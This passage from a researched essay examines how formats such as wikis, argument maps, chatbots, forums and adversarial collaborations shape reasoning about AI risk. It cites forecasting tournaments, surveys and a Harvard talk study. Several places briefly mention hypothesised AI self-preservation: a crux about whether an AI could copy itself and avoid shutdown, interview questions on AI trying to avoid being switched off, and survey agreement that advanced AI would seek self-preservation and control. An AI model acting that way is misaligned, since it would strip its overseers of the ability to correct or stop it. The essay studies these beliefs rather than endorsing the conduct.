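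Grokipedia also damaged its record of past edits. In March, a mass rewrite of the articles apparently broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the log began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected. For example, ten changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales were approved in launch week. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. A site about an ongoing dispute needs a reliable history even more than a general encyclopedia does, because readers may want to know who removed an objection and when.

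### Wikis with one reader

Personal wikis avoid several of these problems. In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how he saved documents in a folder and had a large language model (LLM) organise them into linked pages. Newton's *An LLM wiki changed how I work* describes building a personal wiki for his technology newsletter, Platformer. He gave Claude everything the newsletter had published since 2020. Each morning he saves some news stories, and a script works out where they belong. After just over a month he had more than 1,440 pages, over twice as many as Longterm Wiki.

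Newton had kept such pages by hand, one for each long-running story. As their number grew, he fell behind on updating them and became reluctant to start new ones, which is roughly how small wikis fail. Claude now maintains the pages. He found this most useful for a complicated security breach, when new details came out every few days for weeks. Before writing or speaking about the breach, he would read the wiki's page, then check the original sources to make sure Claude hadn't made anything up.

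Even so, he has to look after it more or less constantly. Pages grow too long, and he admits that his page on Meta, at more than 12,000 words, isn't much use day to day. Parts of the program stop running. He disliked Claude's compressed style so much that he had an OpenAI model rewrite much of the system. He puts up with the upkeep because he uses the pages for his job and enjoys tinkering with them.

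This is close to how the nLab kept going, with mathematicians maintaining notes they needed themselves. Newton chooses the sources, knows the subject and is the first to suffer from a mistake. A researcher who kept a similar wiki on AI risk could probably make it work too. Publishing it would be riskier, because strangers wouldn't know which pages the owner had checked, and the owner would have little reason to update pages that only strangers read.

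### Turning prose into argument maps

Language models could also take over the sorting and labelling that made argument maps tiresome to build. A program that maps a piece of prose has to find the claims, decide which ones support or oppose which, and fill in any premises the writer left out. Finding the claims is the easiest step to check, because the words are on the page. Deciding how they relate takes more judgement. For example, in AISafety.info's answer about the off switch, the program would have to recognise that Russell's remark about fetching coffee serves as a premise, and people also disagree about such cases.

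Unstated premises are the hardest part. A model can nearly always supply one that makes an argument valid, but the writer may not believe it, and critics may then attack a claim that nobody made. Explicit premises can be reported wrongly too. Meyer's thesis gave the wrong versions of Carlsmith's premises, even though Carlsmith had published them in a numbered list.

A post's author is usually the best person to catch such errors. A forum could show authors a draft map of each post before publication and let them correct it, which might take five minutes instead of the hour or more it takes to make one from scratch. Shipman and Marshall proposed something similar in 1999. It would be easy for a forum to run a trial and count how many authors checked the draft and how many claims and links they changed.

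### Whether chatbots still need a shared reference

Some people may no longer need a reference site. The AISafety.info reader who got stuck on "increasingly capable" could have asked a chatbot what it meant and got an answer at the right level. Arbital needed questionnaires, requisites and several versions of each page to match explanations to readers, and did it much less well. With a chatbot, nobody has to argue about whether the off switch should have its own page or belong under corrigibility.

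*Wiki AI*, an essay on LessWrong, compares language models to Wikipedia in its early days. Both are convenient but not fully reliable, and teachers tell students to use either one to find primary sources but not to cite it. But anyone who notices a mistake on Wikipedia can fix it for the next reader, while someone who corrects a chatbot usually improves only their own conversation. The essay therefore finds no good reason to expect chatbots to grow more trustworthy as Wikipedia did. It proposes a tool that would let users highlight a bad passage and explain the problem. The tool would then revise the model's standing instructions and test them on other questions to check that the change hadn't made those answers worse.

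The essay also describes how a researcher could put a model of their own views on their website. Visitors could argue with it, and the researcher would read the best exchanges and revise either the model or their own opinion. This is still only an idea. It would give each critic an immediate reply and keep a named person in charge, but the researcher would have more text to read.

Chatbots rely heavily on existing reference sites. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count by Ahrefs, a company that analyses web traffic. It found about 25 million citations of Wikipedia and about 356,000 of Grokipedia in the answers of several AI systems. If Grokipedia's articles stay frozen, their mistakes will reach people through chatbots even if they have never visited the site.

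But people who get their answer from a chatbot have less reason to visit the source. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human views of Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it partly blamed AI. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, has had far fewer new questions since ChatGPT appeared. Wikipedia can probably withstand its drop in views, but the loss of questions is more serious because each one gave somebody a topic and a person to help, which had kept Yuan writing.

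So chatbots depend on people continuing to write, but not necessarily on a wiki. A model can read Carlsmith's report and Thorstad's criticism directly, and Carlsmith and Thorstad can say whether it has interpreted them correctly. A shared page still offers fixed wording. If two people each ask a chatbot for the off-switch argument, they may get slightly different premises and spend an hour finding out that they disagree only about the phrasing. A few dozen agreed pages would prevent most of that. A model could draft them in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars at most, but somebody would still have to persuade people on both sides to read them closely and agree on the wording.

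## How the formats have shaped the field's reasoning

Even if both sides agreed on the wording of every premise, they might still disagree about how likely the premises are. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out how far careful discussion can narrow such a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

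### Eight weeks of discussion

Eleven of the participants were experts who worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

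| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

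The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. The odds implied by the concerned group's estimate were about 330 times those implied by the sceptics' at the start, and still about 210 times at the end.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI this century and gave similar chances of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years. An argument map headed "AI could cause a catastrophe", with no date, would have hidden most of their disagreement.

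The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the gap. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the first point that group had made about it, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares wanted Carlsmith to take the same point into account.

The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The theory behind the off-switch argument had mostly not persuaded sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would change their estimates. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of its best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents,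 or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

The two groups also had largely different cruxes. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. This makes it harder to draw one map of the debate. Cottier and Shah's diagram, for example, left out premises that most people in AI safety accepted, though a sceptic might dispute them.

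The cruxes rested on broader assumptions. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One forum reader thought they had little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has no precedent to point to. Another replied that this didn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

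All the participants used the same mixture of reading, writing and calls, so this project can't show whether a map would have worked better. But it does suggest that clearer presentation alone wouldn't have brought their views closer together. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects seem to do somewhat better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Scholars in such projects can often run a new study together, which is hard to do when the disagreement is about a catastrophe in 2100.

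### The earlier tournament and the later surveys

The institute had seen the same stubbornness a year before. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a contest that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. It ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

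Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. They suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the next few years.

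Some participants blamed the format. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months and many were tired. One said that comment threads couldn't handle such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls. The 2023 collaboration had calls and far fewer people, but it produced little more agreement, so poor conditions for discussion explain at most part of the disagreement.

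Forecasters have since changed their minds without being asked to debate. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between them more than halved.

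New AI models are the obvious explanation, although the survey can't isolate their effect. It also measured AI's importance, and people can think AI is as important as agriculture without expecting it to kill anyone. But estimates of danger also depend heavily on the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Seeing how AI progresses until 2030 may therefore change experts' estimates more than months of argument changed those of the tournament's participants.

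### Talks, interviews and short readings

Newcomers are easier to persuade. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for about 35 minutes, and took more questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

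| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group, and people answered straight after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The figure for experts is based on two people. Still, the pattern fits the adversarial collaboration, where people who knew the arguments well hardly changed their views. The people with little earlier familiarity also gained the most confidence in their estimates, which is a little worrying after about an hour with one advocate.

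Vael Gates, who studies what AI researchers think about risk, looked for longer-lasting changes. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two large conferences, and asked them about the arguments that advanced AI may not do quite what its designers intended and that it may try to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both arguments. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

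These are self-reports, and a lasting effect could include greater scepticism. But in an interview, people can raise their own objections and get immediate answers, which is sometimes possible in a forum thread but not in an essay. There is better evidence for this kind of exchange on conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on experiments in which an AI gave people evidence against the particular conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Tailored answers might help with AI risk too, but a conspiracy theory usually conflicts with well-documented facts, and nobody has comparable facts about AI systems that don't exist yet.

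Short readings seem to have less effect. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with experience of machine learning about AI safety and gave each person one of four passages at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about AI. Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be chance. Only 87 people reached the questions after the passage, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

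### Private vocabulary and academic isolation

Critics of the forums complain that AI safety has developed its own language and that researchers elsewhere don't read it. Field's survey gives this some support. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) and 33% for the alignment problem. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, a figure the survey's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.

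Specialist terms are obscure in every subject, though. In the same survey, 43% didn't know empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning, and 41% didn't know Markov random fields, a standard kind of statistical model. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. The survey found that 51% of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. In Gates's interviews, only 41% of people had heard of AI alignment, but 55 people accepted the argument about it at some point, and 30 of them hadn't heard the term before.

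The vocabulary may therefore be a bigger obstacle to finding the literature than to understanding the ideas. A machine-learning researcher who wonders whether a model could resist shutdown may not think to search for "corrigibility", so may never find the forum posts on the subject. Style also matters. In a small trial in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings on AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, who preferred the more technical readings, written by and for machine-learning researchers, to the more philosophical essays.

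Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to learn its terms. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration could explain the arguments well, so ignorance can't explain all scepticism.

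All this evidence is about awareness. Counting how often academic papers and forum posts cite each other would measure isolation more directly. Individual examples are mixed. Field's reference list includes journal articles, two posts on X, a MIRI essay and a blog. But *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, reports that many of the field's ideas aren't written down and spread through conversations at AI labs and shared offices. Outsiders can't cite those ideas, whatever format the field prefers. This is testimony from a small group, though it matches the earlier complaints about private Google Docs.

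Shared terms save time for people who know them, and some have spread. "P(doom)", forum slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, has reached Washington. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the term. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. A single probability hides that range, and CSET argues that people who disagree about AI are mostly dealing with this kind of ignorance. Policymakers who borrow the term get a convenient number but may not learn how little the person who estimated it knows.

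### Deference and double counting

It is reasonable to give weight to the opinions of people who know more, but doing so can lead people to count the same evidence several times. Suppose somebody thinks a catastrophe has a 5% chance (odds of 1:19), then reads an essay that should triple the odds, raising the chance to about 14%. Two friends later say that they are worried too. If the reader triples the odds again for each friend, the chance rises to about 59%. But if both friends got their opinion from the same essay, the reader has learned almost nothing new, and the estimate should have stayed near 14%.

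Signed essays make it easy to mistake repeated opinions for independent ones, since many people read the same few authors and later repeat their conclusions without the source. An argument map would help if it listed an essay's argument once and people attached their names to it. Named votes alone, like those on Arbital's claim pages, wouldn't show that three voters had relied on the same author.

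It is harder to show that this has distorted anyone's view of AI risk. The closest evidence comes from the adversarial collaboration, where one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way is sensible if they are studying the evidence, but less so if they are waiting for one another to change their minds. Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk in the tournament overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. They may have been hearing mostly from people like themselves, but people also tend to assume that others agree with them, whether or not they use a forum.

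Beyond that, the evidence for heavy deference is mainly testimony, such as Shah's worry that everyone might pick up a belief from the same newsletter. The survey in which about 45 people named Yudkowsky's writing as a major influence doesn't show whether they had checked his reasoning. Similarly, newcomers at the Harvard talk may have found the arguments convincing or may have trusted a speaker who had written a book. Having an unknown speaker give the same talk to another audience would help to separate these explanations. Even the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave wildly different estimates, which is some evidence against heavy deference.

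In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because people's mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone had copied the same author, they would have made the same mistakes, and taking the median would have improved accuracy very little.

### Quick corrections and dated predictions

Forums also expose work, including work from outside the forum, to many critics at once. In November 2025 an EA Forum user noticed a problem in the first report from the institute's monthly panel. The survey had asked what share of panellists would later pick each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, but the report presented the average answers as the probability that each description would come true. The two can differ greatly. Somebody who is 51% sure that progress will be so fast that everyone picks the fastest description could sensibly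 answer either 51% or 100%.

Another user took up the criticism, and the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report by early December. It also revised its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, and a critic thanked it in the comments there. One correction doesn't show how often the forums catch errors, but this error was technical enough that most journalists and officials would probably have missed it.

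Signed and dated writing also lets people check predictions later. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the experts had given it 8.6%. In MIRI's 2021 conversations, Christiano had made a forecast about as good as the experts', and Yudkowsky had made one better than either group's.

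On four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual results an average chance of 24.6% and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Multiplying the ratios for the four questions, which would favour the experts by about 65 to one, would again be double counting, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts tended to expect faster change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on other topics. For example, climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't yet show whose view of 2100 to trust.

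A failed forecast is more useful when the forecaster wrote down their reasons. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses forecasters who expected models to score around 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by the end of the year. The models fell short. The reviewer found the forecasters' arguments broadly right and was still puzzled by the result. Without those written arguments, the reviewer couldn't have ruled out the most obvious mistakes. A wiki also keeps old versions of its pages, but when several people have edited a forecast, it is harder to tell whose judgement failed.

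### Who joined

The people who use these forums may have been different before they joined. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). One forum user suspected that any expert willing to spend months on such an odd project was unusually open to odd ideas, including AI catastrophe. If the forums attract people like that, their users would give high estimates even without any effect from the format.

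The Harvard audience is a clear case of selection. Its median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The Harvard question added the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers, but the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, audience members who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as those who had read little.

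In Field's survey, by contrast, people who knew the terms tended to be more worried. But about one in eleven respondents worked on AI safety. They knew the terms from their job, and some had presumably taken it because they were worried. None of these surveys can show whether reading about AI risk causes worry or results from it. The random assignment of passages in Field's survey avoids that problem, but all four passages were ordinary prose, so it compared arguments rather than formats.

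The format of a question can change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities. But a public claim page that collects answers as percentages could still show far more worry than one that collects them from the same readers as odds.
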